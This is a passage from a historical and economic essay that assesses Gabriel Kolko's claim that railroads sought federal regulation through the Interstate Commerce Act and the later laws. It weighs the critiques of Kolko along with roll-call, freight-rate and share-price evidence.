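Rothbard goes further and argues that the final Act in effect legalized pools, because it made any joint rate that railroads filed with the Commission the legal rate. That seems too strong, because the words he quotes forbade departures from a filed rate but did not permit competitors to agree on what to file. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1897 that such agreements broke the antitrust law.

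Railroads supported the Hepburn Act selectively. George W. Perkins, a partner of the banker J. P. Morgan, wrote to Morgan in June 1906 that the act would work out for the "ultimate and great good of the railroads" because it had ended rebates. The Pennsylvania Railroad reported that its published rates were now practically secure, so it could sell the shares it had bought in its competitors. The New York Central stopped giving flour merchants free storage. One trade journal observed that the complaints were coming from shippers.

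None of this is praise for the power to set maximum rates, the part of the Act that mattered most to shippers. Kolko argued that the railroads' protests of 1904 and 1905 were aimed mainly at a different measure, the Esch-Townsend bill, which would have let the Commission fix definite rates. Hilton suggested that even a ceiling could help a cartel. If the Commission sets a maximum rate of $1.00 on a route, every line knows what the others are likely to charge. But a ceiling doesn't stop a line from charging 90 cents, and this looks like the weakest part of the argument about 1906.

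### How far the Commission served them

President Cleveland's first appointments to the Interstate Commerce Commission support Kolko's case. The chairman, Thomas Cooley, was a distinguished judge who had arbitrated for Fink's pool since 1882 and served as a receiver for the bankrupt Wabash railroad. Another commissioner had been a railroad attorney. A third, Aldace Walker, wrote in 1887 that relaxing the short-haul rule was already preventing rate wars, and that intelligent railroad men thought this was better than a pool.

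In 1889, after meeting the commissioners, 22 western railroads formed the Inter-State Commerce Railway Association to keep rates up and report violations of the Act. Walker resigned from the Commission to run it. According to Rothbard, the Commission approved of the arrangement and endorsed rates that other such associations had set. By 1890 the Detroit and Indianapolis boards of trade wanted Congress to repeal the Act because, they said, it protected railroads and raised rates.

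But the association collapsed in a rate war that same spring, and rates kept falling through the 1890s. The Commission was friendly to the railroads in those years but of limited use to them, because it could not force anyone to keep rates up. After 1910 it had stronger powers, and it used them to refuse the rate increases that railroads requested. Rothbard admits that organized shippers had gained influence by then, and an editor's note to his chapter says that shippers ultimately captured the Commission. Sciabarra (2021), in *Revisiting Kolko's Triumph of Conservatism*, cites work by the economist Patrick Newman that allows for such reversals, since it holds that control of an agency shifts as presidents replace its commissioners.

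Kolko maintained that railroad leaders favored federal regulation even after the Commission's refusals. *The Day of the Manchester School and Laissez Faire Is Gone* (2019), a blog post that reprints some of his pages, takes its title from a March 1911 speech by the railroad president Fairfax Harrison. Speaking a month after the Commission turned the railroads down, Harrison said he did not regret the end of laissez-faire. Kolko argued that competition could never assure railroads of higher rates when profits were low, but a commission might. He named one notable exception, Howard Elliott of the Northern Pacific, who still wanted something close to laissez-faire.

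Some of the other statements on those pages are less enthusiastic about regulation than Kolko's summary of them. William Sproule of the Southern Pacific said in 1912 that railroads *accepted* the principle of regulation. H. U. Mudge of the Rock Island said most railroad men now thought it would have been better to concede federal control of rates from the start, which implies they had resisted it. Kolko commented that Mudge saw history "somewhat hazily".

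### The Olney letter

Charles E. Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad (not the Perkins who was Morgan's partner), had asked Richard Olney if he could do something to get rid of the Commission. In a letter of December 1892, Olney advised him to "utilize" it instead. He predicted that the Commission would come to favor the railroads, and wrote that it satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

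Olney's prediction fits Kolko's argument well, but his letter is also partly evidence against the claim that railroads wanted regulation. Nearly six years after the Act passed, Perkins, the president of a major railroad, wanted the Commission abolished, and his lawyer had to talk him out of it. Kolko could treat Perkins as an exception, like Elliott, but then the letter would show only that one lawyer had seen an advantage his client had missed.

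Olney also valued the Commission because it did very little and kept the public quiet, whereas Fink wanted an authority strong enough to enforce rates on every railroad. These aims call for opposite kinds of agency, but the evidence of railroad support for regulation combines the two.

### Political capitalism, Stigler and the bribed official

Kolko called the larger pattern "political capitalism", a term he took from the sociologist Max Weber, according to U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *Gabriel Kolko's Contribution* (2014). He defined it as "the utilization of political outlets to attain conditions of stability, predictability, and security", as quoted in C4SS's *Political Capitalism*. Stability meant an end to ruinous competition and erratic swings in the economy. Kolko thought the new federal agencies protected established firms from unpredictable politics as well as unwanted rivals,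 according to the Future of Freedom Foundation's *Gabriel Kolko Revisited* (2013).

Kolko thought that business and political leaders broadly agreed on what was good for the country, so his argument does not depend on bribery. In a line quoted in a 2015 Econlib article by Robert Bradley and Roger Donway, he wrote that "no one had to be cajoled in a sinister manner". The two groups also overlapped. Of 53 railroad presidents in the 1870s, 28 held political jobs before or during their presidencies, and another 14 did so afterward. Kolko also thought the railroads had helped shape the regulatory agency from the beginning, so his account does not require an agency that starts out honest and goes bad.

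George Stigler reached a similar conclusion in 1971 with a different argument. In his theory, an industry obtains regulation in exchange for votes and money. The state can provide subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. A few firms with a great deal at stake organize more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little, so the industry usually gets the regulation it wants.

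Stigler's theory covers every regulated industry and does not require the buyer and seller of regulation to share an outlook, while Kolko made a claim about particular people in one period. ZNetwork's *Gabriel Kolko's Unfinished Revolution* stresses that Kolko saw the rise of giant corporations as the result of deliberate policy and rejected the idea that economic forces had made it inevitable. His case therefore depends heavily on letters and testimony, whereas Stigler was willing to infer purposes from results.

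Both accounts have to explain how railroads that could not cooperate on prices managed to cooperate in politics. One plausible answer is that cooperation is easier to sustain on lobbying than on prices. A railroad loses traffic the same week if it keeps its rates up while a rival cuts them, but it loses almost nothing by testifying for a bill while a rival stays silent.

### Why the left and the libertarians both wanted him

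Kolko was on the left, and his first readers included New Left historians of the 1960s such as William Appleman Williams, James Weinstein and Martin Sklar. They challenged older historians who had described the reforms of the early 1900s as popular victories over big business. If the railroads had wanted the ICC, the first major federal regulatory agency was not a popular victory, and liberal reform had helped to preserve corporate power. Several of these writers called the result "corporate liberalism".

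Rothbard drew a different lesson from the same history. He argued that if railroads needed the government to suppress competition, then competition must have been strong, and monopoly was a product of the state more than of the market. He wanted to remove the state's power to help businesses suppress competition. In 1972 he and the historian Ronald Radosh edited a collection by writers from both camps.

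Kolko rejected the libertarian version of his argument. In 1973 he called free-market economics a "quaint irrelevancy" and said no such system had ever existed. Libertarians have since disagreed among themselves about what the railroads were asking for. Bradley and Donway think a court in a free market could enforce a pooling contract as it enforces other contracts. Under Rothbard's principles it could not, because he thought the law should not enforce a promise when no goods had changed hands. Fink's 1879 plan would also fail Bradley and Donway's test, because it had a federal commission turn the agreed rates into law.

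## The case against Kolko

Kolko drew most of his evidence from what railroad men wrote and what they told Congress. Critics have asked whether he quoted them fairly, and whether they meant what they said when they faced hostile legislation. Critics have also argued that other groups were responsible for the laws, and that the Commission did the railroads more harm than good.

### The quotations

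Bradley and Donway have checked Kolko's sources more closely than anyone else, in *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* (2013) and a later Econlib article. Both men favor free markets, and they think libertarians trusted Kolko too readily.

One of their most serious complaints concerns Albert Fink, the head of the railroad pool, who testified before a House committee in March 1882. Kolko quoted him as saying that "the first step … should be to legalize" the management of railroads under the pooling plan. The ellipsis replaces the words "to that end". Fink had been discussing what Congress should do if the railroads' voluntary efforts failed and it had to step in, and the "end" was government help for those efforts. Without the missing words, Fink seems to want a law at once, when he was describing the start of a plan that Congress might never need. Kolko also left out Fink's statement on the next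 page of the testimony that government should not interfere "at the present stage, and perhaps not at any time".

Kolko has a partial defense. He noted before the quotation that Fink claimed to prefer a congressional investigation first, so he did not entirely hide the delay. Fink had also described the same law two years earlier, when he told the House committee in *Argument Before the Committee of Commerce* (1880) that the only legislation required was a law to "legalize, and even to enforce" cooperation among railroads.

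He explained why with an example. Suppose the Baltimore & Ohio charges every shipper 40 cents per hundred pounds from Chicago to New York, and the Pennsylvania charges every shipper 25 cents. Each railroad treats its own customers equally, as Reagan's bill required, but one merchant still pays 15 cents more than his neighbor. Fink thought that only an agreement between the railroads could prevent this, and Reagan's bill banned such agreements. (He did not mention that the first merchant could switch to the Pennsylvania.)

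Fink was willing to let a federal commission supervise the pools, and he said that a law enforcing their agreements would settle the whole railroad problem. But he would not force any railroad to join a pool, and he told the committee that he did not want Congress to pass the enforcement law yet. He asked only that a commission collect the facts and that Congress leave the pools alone for now. His own pool was a year old and was holding its rates, which may be why he was in no hurry.

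Kolko was therefore right that Fink hoped Congress would eventually enforce the pools. But Kolko's ellipsis makes it hard to see that Fink preferred no law at all to the one Congress was considering.

Bradley and Donway also traced Kolko's claim that a railroad attorney had apparently drafted the 1876 bill against rebates. Kolko cited a 1957 article by the historian Gerald Nash, who had relied on an anonymous column that the Chicago Daily Tribune printed in January 1880, four years after the bill. The columnist mentioned the attorney, who worked for the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad, to explain why a "Mr. Gowan" of that company had just endorsed the principles of Reagan's bill. But other newspapers reported that Franklin Gowen, the company's president, had attacked the bill. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, he gave it one of its "severest poundings" so far.

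Kolko's account of the drafting therefore rests on one unreliable witness. The story could still be true, because a company could have favored the 1876 bill and opposed the 1880 bill. Between the two bills, Reagan's committee added a ban on pools, which the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* describes as the railroads' main objection.

The clearest misquotation is in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), Kolko's earlier book about business in general. He quoted Andrew Carnegie's remark that only "government control" would solve the problem, and presented it as a comment on price competition in steel. But Carnegie was writing about the risk that monopolies in steel, tobacco, sugar and oil might set whatever prices they liked.

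Bradley and Donway wrongly accused Kolko of altering a quotation from the railroad president J. J. Hill. They withdrew the charge after learning that he had copied it correctly from a magazine, while they had checked it against a reprint with an extra word. They still say he changed Hill's meaning by cutting the start of the sentence. Their Econlib article does not dispute Kolko's evidence about the Elkins Act.

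### Accepting regulation and wanting it

Even an accurate quotation can mislead if the speaker was bargaining. Bradley and Donway argue that Kolko ignored the threat of harsher legislation, which the historian Thomas McCraw called "the gun behind the door".

Their main example is Charles Francis Adams Jr., who testified before Cullom's Senate committee in 1885 as president of the Union Pacific. He first recommended an advisory commission like the one he had led in Massachusetts. When the senators made clear that they wanted more, he accepted some minor rules, such as a ban on free passes, and advised them to add to the commission's powers slowly. In the 1884 letter that Kolko read as a cynical plan to control the regulators, Adams had explained that a somewhat stronger commission could head off "a demand for extreme legislation".

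Suppose one railroad executive would prefer no federal law, would tolerate an advisory commission, and fears a commission that sets rates. A second executive has wanted an advisory commission all along. If Congress is about to pass something, both will testify for the advisory commission, so a historian can't tell from their testimony which of them wanted regulation. The historian has to look at what railroad men asked for when Congress was less likely to act.

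Charles Perkins wanted to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1892, even though it had done his railroad little harm. But in 1901 Alexander Cassatt of the Pennsylvania Railroad sought a law against rebates, though no hostile bill forced him to act. Executives like Cassatt seem to have wanted federal help against their customers and competitors more than they wanted a federal regulator.

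Other historians had also found that railroad men had mixed feelings about regulation. In *Regulation in America*, a review of the literature, McCraw (1975) notes that Lee Benson found them supporting it "somewhat reluctantly", and that Thomas Cochran had reached a similar conclusion in a study of railroad leaders.

Kolko could answer that the railroads' reluctance matters little, because a company that helps write the least harmful version of a law has still influenced it. Bradley and Donway concede that the owners of long-distance railroads sought uniform national rules and were willing to accept stricter regulation to get them. This reply supports the claim that railroads influenced Congress, but not Kolko's claim that they were the leading advocates of regulation.

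### Merchants, farmers and the Commission's own staff

In *Merchants, Farmers, and Railroads* (1955), Benson argued that New York merchants played the largest part in the campaign for regulation. Fink's testimony helps explain their anger. Under the railroads' agreements, freight from Chicago cost two cents less per hundred pounds to Philadelphia than to New York, and three cents less to Baltimore. A New York grain exporter could lose business to Baltimore because of this difference, so the merchants had reason to attack the pools whatever the railroads wanted.

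In a 1967 article on businessmen and the 1887 Act, Edward Purcell found that no single group was in charge. Businessmen took different sides depending on how the new national economy affected them, and many who felt threatened by it looked to the federal government for protection. Purcell agrees with Kolko that businessmen wanted regulation, but he mostly had the railroads' customers in mind.

In *Roots of Reform* (1999), the political scientist Elizabeth Sanders argues that farmers and their representatives in the South and West supplied much of the political force behind the economic legislation of the period, and that they preferred explicit prohibitions to a commission with discretion. John Reagan of Texas fits this description well.

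The ban on pools is hard to reconcile with Kolko's view that shippers were too divided or inarticulate to lead. Shippers who only repeated the railroads' demands would not have asked for the ban.

Harbeson defends the older view that Congress regulated railroads to protect shippers from monopoly and discrimination. He accepts that the Elkins Act increased railroad earnings by stopping secret discounts, but points out that nobody had shown that it raised published rates significantly or made earnings unreasonable. He also cites Judge Henry Friendly, who considered the Commission's early Louisville and Nashville decision a model for administrators. In that decision, Thomas Cooley explained when a railroad could charge less for a longer trip. Kolko's supporters can reply that a well-argued decision may still favor the industry and that Cooley had worked for Fink's pool, though his past does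 not show that his reasoning was wrong.

*The Political Capitalism of Gabriel Kolko* (Burt 2015) describes how the Commission also pressed Congress to strengthen its powers from 1897, when the Supreme Court left it nearly powerless, until 1906. Its chief statistician, the economist Henry Carter Adams, drafted parts of the Hepburn Act. Burt, a former railroad executive and critic of regulation, may exaggerate the influence of reformers. Still, Adams's part in the drafting shows that the Commission's staff had aims of their own, which Kolko's division between railroads and shippers leaves out.

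### Whether the Commission starved the railroads

Albro Martin, a business historian, thought Kolko had the results of regulation backward. In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), he argued that the Commission used its new powers after 1906 to hold rates down while wages and the prices of fuel and materials rose. Profits fell, investors lost interest, and the railroads could not build what they needed before the First World War. He estimated that they invested $5.6 billion less from 1907 to 1914 than they would have if investment had kept pace with traffic, as it had before.

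Martin also argued that the railroads made friendly remarks about the Commission because they had to be diplomatic. They hoped to win their next rate case, and they feared the states more. This could explain why Fairfax Harrison welcomed the end of laissez-faire a month after the Commission had refused the rate increases of 1910.

*Political-Legal Institutions and the Railroad Financing Mix, 1885-1929* (Schiffman, 2001) used railroad accounts to test Martin's argument. From 1910 to 1916, general prices rose 4.8% a year, while average railroad rates fell 0.34% a year. Total dividends fell 2.8% a year, after growing 9.7% a year in the previous decade. By June 1916, bankrupt companies operated 14.7% of the country's railroad mileage, the highest share since 1896.

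Later dividend figures weaken one of Kolko's main pieces of economic evidence. He pointed out that the share of railroad stock paying dividends rose from 39% in 1888 to 67% in 1910. Schiffman objects that Kolko stopped there, although Kolko's book continues to 1916. By 1915 the share had dropped to 58%.

Schiffman then estimated what the railroads would have earned if the Commission had tied rates to the cost of living from January 1911. He assumed that traffic would have stayed the same, since shippers had no serious alternative to railroads. To turn the extra revenue into profit, he used the relationship between changes in revenue and changes in profit from 1890 to 1910. His results, in millions of dollars, imply these gains:

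| Year | Actual profit | Extra revenue from higher rates | Extra profit, as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 453 | 119 | 186 |
| 1913 | 547 | 181 | 293 |
| 1914 | 395 | 156 | 324 |
| 1915 | 355 | 380 | 351 |
| 1916 | 671 | 1,155 | 1,168 |

The estimates for 1912 to 1914 are too high. If a railroad charges more for the same traffic, its profit cannot rise by more than its revenue, yet the estimated gain in profit for 1914 is twice the gain in revenue. The method assumes that higher rates bring the same savings as more traffic. The figure for 1915 is more believable and implies that profits that year could have roughly doubled. The huge gain for 1916 depends on a wartime jump in prices, which no commission would have let the railroads pass on to shippers in full. Even with these corrections, the refusals cost the railroads a great deal.

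It is less certain that they ruined the railroads' access to capital. Schiffman describes other obstacles. In 1906 New York barred life insurance companies from buying railroad stock, and nineteen other states did the same by the end of 1907. Railroads also had to compete for investors with industrial companies and, after 1914, with the Allied governments. The timing is also in doubt, since Martin's own figures show that railroads issued $317 million of stock in 1912, nearly a third more than in any previous year.

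McCraw objects that Martin blamed the Commission for a long decline that was caused more by trucks, cars and airlines. This objection is strong against Martin's account of later decades but much weaker for 1910 to 1916, when few shippers could send freight any distance by truck.

Kolko can still say that people often ask for a law and then regret it. Cassatt could not have known in 1901 what the Commission would do ten years later, so we can learn little from Martin's evidence about what Cassatt wanted. But that evidence does refute the claim that the Commission went on serving the railroads until 1916.

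### Rate regulation as industrial policy

Kolko and Martin both measured regulation mainly by its effect on the railroads. Maggor (2024), in *Escaping the Periphery*, asks what regulation was meant to do for everyone else. He argues that Americans used rate regulation as industrial policy, a government effort to influence which industries grow and where. In his account, midwestern farmers and their allies wanted to stop the region from becoming a mere supplier of grain and raw materials to the East.

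Short-haul rules could work somewhat like a tariff. If a state forces a railroad to lower its local rates, the railroad may raise its long-distance rates to make up the lost revenue. Coal and timber then reach an Iowa factory more cheaply, while plows from the East cost more to deliver.

In *Developmental Tracks* (Phenomenal World, 2025), Maggor restates his argument and quotes midwesterners who told the Senate committee much the same thing. J. M. Joseph, an Iowa farmer, complained that railroad policy seemed designed to "keep us producers of raw material". S. J. Loughran, a Des Moines machinist and newspaperman, said eastern manufacturers could ship goods to almost any point in Iowa for less than Iowa manufacturers paid to ship within the state. William Dean, a trader from St. Paul, thought higher rates to the coast would encourage manufacturers to move west.

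This testimony is good evidence that some shippers had thought carefully about regulation and had their own reasons for wanting it. They were more articulate than Kolko supposed. But Dean and the railroads both wanted higher long-distance rates. A short-haul rule that raised those rates could please both, so Maggor's evidence is compatible with a coalition that included the railroads.

The evidence for the policy's effects is weaker. Maggor notes that manufacturing employment in the Midwest grew from about 125,000 in 1860 to more than 1.1 million in 1900. Some of that growth came before the first rate laws, and the Supreme Court made the federal short-haul rule largely ineffective in 1897. State regulation may have contributed, but the region also had coal, iron ore and a large market of its own.

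Maggor also quotes railroad presidents who fought regulation fiercely. Alexander Mitchell of the Milwaukee line complained in 1874 that regulation deprived investors of a reasonable return, and Timothy Blackstone of the Chicago and Alton was still protesting in 1889. But both men were attacking state regulation, and Kolko had always said that railroads preferred federal regulation to state regulation.

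Buck's recent history is harder for Kolko to answer because it concedes that the railroads shaped the law of 1887. Buck argues, however, that they wanted a much weaker commission than Congress created. Adams's testimony supports this, since he asked for a board that could only advise. The railroads had something close to such a board ten years later, which Kolko could cite in his defense, but they got it by winning in the Supreme Court. If they had controlled the drafting of the law, they would have had less need to fight it in court.

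### Which version of the claim survives

The historian Maury Klein, whom Burt quotes, concluded in the 1990s that critics had "pretty thoroughly demolished" Kolko's version of regulatory capture. Judging by the documents alone, that verdict is fair for Kolko's broadest claim, that railroads were the most important advocates of federal regulation from 1877 to 1916. In 1880 Fink asked Congress not to pass a law for the time being, and in 1885 Adams wanted a commission without power. Merchants and farmers demanded rules that the railroads opposed, and after 1910 the Commission refused rate increases that the railroads badly needed.

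A narrower version of Kolko's claim survives. Many railroad leaders wanted the federal government to suppress rebates and make rate agreements binding. They helped to shape the 1887 Act without controlling it, and in 1903 they got a law that one of their own lawyers had drafted. Letters and testimony are less useful for judging how much their pressure mattered in 1887, so later scholars turned to roll-call votes and railroad share prices.

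## What votes, freight rates and share prices show

### The southern votes

On July 30, 1886, the House of Representatives chose the Reagan bill over the Cullom bill by 134 votes to 104. Members from the former Confederacy backed the Reagan bill 57 to 4. Without their votes, it would have lost 100 to 77.

Poole and Rosenthal analyze this vote and the other House roll calls on railroad regulation from 1878 to 1887 in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (1993). Only 5% of voting members from New England and 18% of those from the Middle Atlantic states sided with Reagan. Party loyalty explains part of the split, but Democrats from New England, the Middle Atlantic and the West voted against Reagan 14 to 10.

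Kolko suggested that southern merchants opposed regulation, but he did not comment on southern congressmen's heavy support for it. Poole and Rosenthal suggest one reason for that support was that northern investors increasingly controlled the South's railroads, so lower rates would keep money in the South that would otherwise have gone north. The House debates hardly mention southern routes, probably because nobody needed to persuade the southerners.

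To test whether members were voting on railroads in particular or following broader loyalties, Poole and Rosenthal compared two ways of predicting each member's vote. The first used measures of local economic interest compiled by Gilligan and colleagues, such as the railroad capital in a member's state, the return on that capital and the value of farmland. The second used the member's general voting record.

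In the second method, a computer program places members on a flat map so that those who usually voted together are close to each other. A member's left-right position depends almost entirely on how often he sided with southern Democrats. The vertical position roughly separates farm districts from big cities. For each roll call, the program divides the map with a straight line and predicts that everyone on one side votes yes and everyone on the other votes no. The line can shift from one roll call to the next, but the members stay where they are.

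The two methods differed most on the three closest votes. The table gives the share of members each one classified correctly:

| Vote | Guessing the majority side every time | Local economic interest | General voting record | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace Reagan's bill with Cullom's, July 27, 1886 | 55% | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| Reagan's bill or Cullom's, July 30, 1886 | 56% | 81% | 92% | 96% |
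| Take up the final compromise, January 17, 1887 | 55% | 77% | 91% | 90% |

On final passage, which the House approved by 219 to 41, neither method did noticeably better than guessing that everyone would vote yes.

The map is built partly from the railroad votes it is supposed to explain, but they are a small part of it. A member who served three terms had about 900 chances to vote, and only about 40 of them concerned railroads. Poole and Rosenthal also drew a simpler map from 161 earlier roll calls in the same Congress, only four of them on railroads, and it predicted the later railroad votes about as well.

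A better objection is that the comparison favored ideology over economic interest. The economic measures are mostly state averages, so a congressman from Pittsburgh gets the same figures as one from a Pennsylvania farm county. A member's general voting record also reflects economic interests. If he votes for silver coinage because a colleague has promised to support him on railroads, he is serving his district, but his vote counts as ideology. Abram Hewitt, a New York Democrat, saw silver and railroad regulation as the same fight. He complained in 1884 that the House that had forced silver on the country was now attacking its commerce.

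Votes on separate parts of the bill also test whether members followed local interest. A ban on rebates, a short-haul rule and a commission would each have helped different districts, so members voting on local interest should have divided differently on each. Poole and Rosenthal show in their later study that the House divided in much the same way on all of them.

Opponents came closest to breaking Reagan's coalition with an amendment on another subject. In December 1884 O'Hara, a Black Republican from North Carolina, proposed banning racial discrimination in passenger service, and the House adopted his amendment. He may well have been sincere, but many Republicans probably hoped that southerners would now abandon the bill. Reagan's side saved the bill with an amendment allowing "separate but equal" facilities, which passed 132 to 124.

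The votes count against Kolko's claim that railroads were the law's leading advocates. Even on final passage, members from states with high railroad returns were less likely to vote yes. But a roll call only records members' choices between texts already written. Gilligan and colleagues argue in *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989) that committees could veto proposals and that any bill had to satisfy two chambers in which different interests were strong. Railroads could have exerted influence through the Senate's insistence on a commission without it showing up in a House vote. Poole and Rosenthal accept that members must have bargained hard over the economics before they voted.

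### Freight rates after 1887

If the Act helped railroads keep prices high, the effect should appear first in the long-haul markets where rate wars had been worst. The economist Paul MacAvoy studied those markets in *The Economic Effects of Regulation* (1965), which covers the eastern railroad cartels between 1870 and 1900. Priest's *The Uncertain Welfare Effects of Railroad Competition and Railroad Regulation, 1870-1900* (2016) credits him with detecting and measuring railroads' cheating on the cartels' agreed prices, chiefly for grain going from Chicago to New York.

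MacAvoy found that long-haul rates rose and became steadier after 1887. A stronger cartel would produce both changes. Short-haul rates fell in the same years, and even scholars who think the Act served the railroads accept this.

Two economists objected to the conclusion that the Act had strengthened the cartels. Richard Zerbe questioned in 1980 whether the statistics supported it, and Thomas Ulen argued in 1983 that the rates could have risen without the Commission's help. When demand is strong and steady, a railroad's trains are already full, so it has little to gain by undercutting its rivals, and a private cartel can hold together without the law. Gilligan and colleagues, who summarize this debate, describe the rise in long-haul rates as moderate.

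Ulen's objection is difficult to answer with rates alone, because nobody observed what rates would have been without the Act. Joskow and Rose (1987), in *The Effects of Economic Regulation*, warn that the effects of regulation are meaningless without a stated basis for comparison, and that an unregulated market need not be a competitive one. Suppose the grain rate was 20 cents per hundred pounds in 1888. The Act seems to have raised rates a great deal compared with a rate war at 12 cents, but it lowered them compared with a working pool that charged 25 cents. Before 1887 the eastern railroads alternated between rate wars and pools.

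The rates also do not show whether railroad owners gained. Long-haul rates rose and short-haul rates fell, so profits could have moved either way.

### How a fairness rule can raise profits

The short-haul rule itself could have pushed local and long-haul rates in the directions historians have found. Gilligan and colleagues built a model in which each railroad has a local market to itself and competes with other railroads for long-haul traffic. Before the rule, its local rate is higher than its long-haul rate, and the rule forces the two together.

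Take an invented railroad that carries 100 tons of short-haul freight at $10 a ton and 300 tons of long-haul freight at $6. It earns $1,000 on the first and $1,800 on the second, or $2,800 altogether. The rule now makes it charge everyone the same price:

| Situation | Short haul | Long haul | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 100 tons at $10 | 300 tons at $6 | $2,800 |
| One price of $8, volumes hold | 100 tons at $8 | 300 tons at $8 | $3,200 |
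| One price of $8, some long-haul traffic leaves | 100 tons at $8 | 250 tons at $8 | $2,800 |
| One price of $8, more of it leaves | 100 tons at $8 | 200 tons at $8 | $2,400 |
| Competition keeps the long-haul price at $6 | 100 tons at $6 | 300 tons at $6 | $2,400 |

If shipping volumes don't change, a rule meant to protect local shippers saves them $200 and costs long-haul shippers $600, so the railroad gains $400. The railroad and local shippers therefore share an interest in the rule, at the expense of the long-haul shippers who had benefited from competition. A ban on private cloud discounts could likewise raise a hyperscaler's revenue.

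The gain disappears if a sixth of the long-haul traffic leaves, perhaps for a canal boat or a lake steamer. But the railroad saves the cost of carrying the lost freight. If each ton costs $2 to haul, profit before the rule was $2,000, and the railroad could lose about 67 long-haul tons before profit fell below that level. Lower local rates might also attract new local freight. Both effects change the break-even point, but the result still depends on how many long-haul customers stay.

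The railroad had not already charged $8 for long hauls because its rivals would have taken the traffic. The rule makes it more expensive for them to undercut it. Suppose every line now charges $8 and one considers cutting its long-haul price to $7. Without the rule, it would lose $300 on its existing long-haul freight and need 60 new tons, at a profit of $5 each, to make up the loss. With the rule, it would also have to cut its local price, so it would lose $400 and need 80 new tons.

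A line with no local freight would still need only 60 new tons, so the rule would not discourage it from starting a rate war. In the model, the rule also fails to raise long-haul rates if competition is so fierce that no railroad expects its own decisions to affect those rates. Then only local rates adjust, as in the last row of the table. Gilligan and colleagues conclude that theory can't settle whether railroads gained on balance, so they turned to share prices.

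### What investors paid for railroad shares

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price should change as soon as investors expect a law to raise or lower those profits. In an event study, economists estimate how a share would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and treat any remaining change around the date of a law or ruling as its effect. According to Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization*, rules that protect consumers from market power should lower the value of the regulated firms, while rules that firms use to limit competition may raise it.

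Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, applied the method to the 1887 Act and to later laws and court decisions. She found that the Act raised railroad share prices significantly, and that they fell when courts severely restricted the Commission's powers in the 1890s. She concluded that the results support the view that railroads welcomed regulation because it helped them enforce cartel-like agreements.

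The rise in share prices in 1887 is the weaker half of her evidence. Share prices react to how a law differs from what investors expected, and many may have expected something worse. If they had feared Reagan's bill and Congress passed a milder compromise, railroad shares would have risen even if every owner would have preferred no law.

The later falls in share prices are harder to explain as relief. If the Commission had been only a burden, railroad shares should have risen when judges weakened it. The Alabama Midland decision of 1897, which largely disabled the short-haul rule, would have hurt owners if the rule had been supporting long-haul rates. But the Trans-Missouri decision of the same year took away the railroads' legal means of agreeing on rates, which would have hurt them whatever they thought of the Commission. Any estimate for 1897 has to separate the effects of the two decisions.

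In a 1987 study, Gilligan and colleagues asked which railroads gained and whether any shippers also gained. They used monthly share returns from 1884 to 1888 for five groups of railroads and for coal mining companies, which stood in for short-haul shippers. They looked for unusual returns in October and November 1886, around the *Wabash* decision, and in April and May 1887, when the new Commission began to interpret the short-haul rule.

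Coal shares did about 9% better than expected in the first period, and shares in the eastern railroads of Fink's old pool did 7.7% better than expected in the second. The coal estimate is about twice its standard error, a measure of how much it could be off by chance, and the eastern railroad estimate is about two and a half times its standard error. The estimates for western railroads, the Iowa lines and a group of mostly local lines were all positive but too small to distinguish from chance.

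The *Wabash* decision is difficult to use as evidence about the federal law, because it also freed railroads from state control of interstate rates, and investors may have welcomed that. The coal shares help separate the two explanations, since short-haul shippers had no reason to welcome the end of state protection unless they expected federal protection to replace it. But some railroads owned coal mines, so coal shares are an imperfect guide to how farmers and small merchants fared.

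Gilligan and colleagues then tested two explanations for the railroads' gains. The railroads whose pools kept failing did not gain the most, as they should have if the Act had helped by supporting cartels. Gains were larger where railroads earned more on their capital, which Gilligan and colleagues took as a sign of local monopoly, and smaller where farmland was valuable and farmers had more influence over state regulators. This pattern fits the short-haul model better than Kolko's account.

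The comparison is a thin basis for choosing between them because it uses three characteristics to explain differences among only five groups of railroads. Its figure for return on capital is gross revenue divided by investment, so a busy line with high costs could appear more profitable than it was.

The 1990 journal version of the study by Gilligan and colleagues is also less favorable to their explanation. It still finds that the prospect of the Act brought railroads and shippers unusual gains in the pattern the model predicts. But it reports that the Commission's early rulings on the short-haul rule reversed some of the railroads' gains, in a way that does not fit with the rule being an important part of early regulation. The Commission had suspended the rule for transcontinental lines within weeks of starting work, so the spring of 1887 was not a clean test of a strict rule.

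### How little these tests can detect

*Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data* (Binder, 1985) identified a problem with all of this research. It examined twenty major changes in regulation since 1887 and found that share prices, whether monthly or daily, revealed surprisingly little about their effects, because investors had usually seen the changes coming.

Suppose a law will add $10 to the value of a $100 share, and investors already think it 80% likely to pass. They have built $8 into the price, so on the day it passes the share rises by only $2. If V is the law's full effect on the share and p is the probability that investors gave it beforehand, the rise on passage is

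**(1 − p) × V**

In the mid-1880s, shares in the eastern pool's railroads commonly moved by about 6% in a month for many reasons, so a 2% rise from any one of them would be almost impossible to detect.

Two years of rival bills had given investors plenty of warning of the 1887 Act, so an event study that found no effect in 1887 would prove very little. Prager did find an effect, which is more informative. But when a test is this weak, the effects large enough to detect tend to be overestimates, so her study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

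Later events are somewhat easier to study because the Commission decided particular cases. Mullin (2000), in *Railroad Revisionists Revisited*, examined its refusals of rate increases between 1910 and 1917. Several caused statistically significant and economically important falls in railroad share prices. When the government took over the railroads in 1917, the shares rose sharply. Mullin reads this as a sign that investors were glad to escape the Commission, though some may have been expecting generous government payments.

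Mullin and Prager can both be right, because the powers the Commission had in 1887 could help railroads keep prices up, but by 1910 it had gained powers that let it hold prices down.

### Gaining from someone else's law

The law's most dependable supporters in the House came from the region most hostile to northern capital, yet, judging by share prices, the railroads' owners appear to have profited when it passed. Both can be true if an industry can gain from a law it did not write. Gilligan and colleagues take this view of the ICC, which they think benefited both railroads and short-haul shippers and was neither purely a cartel device nor purely a remedy for railroad abuses.

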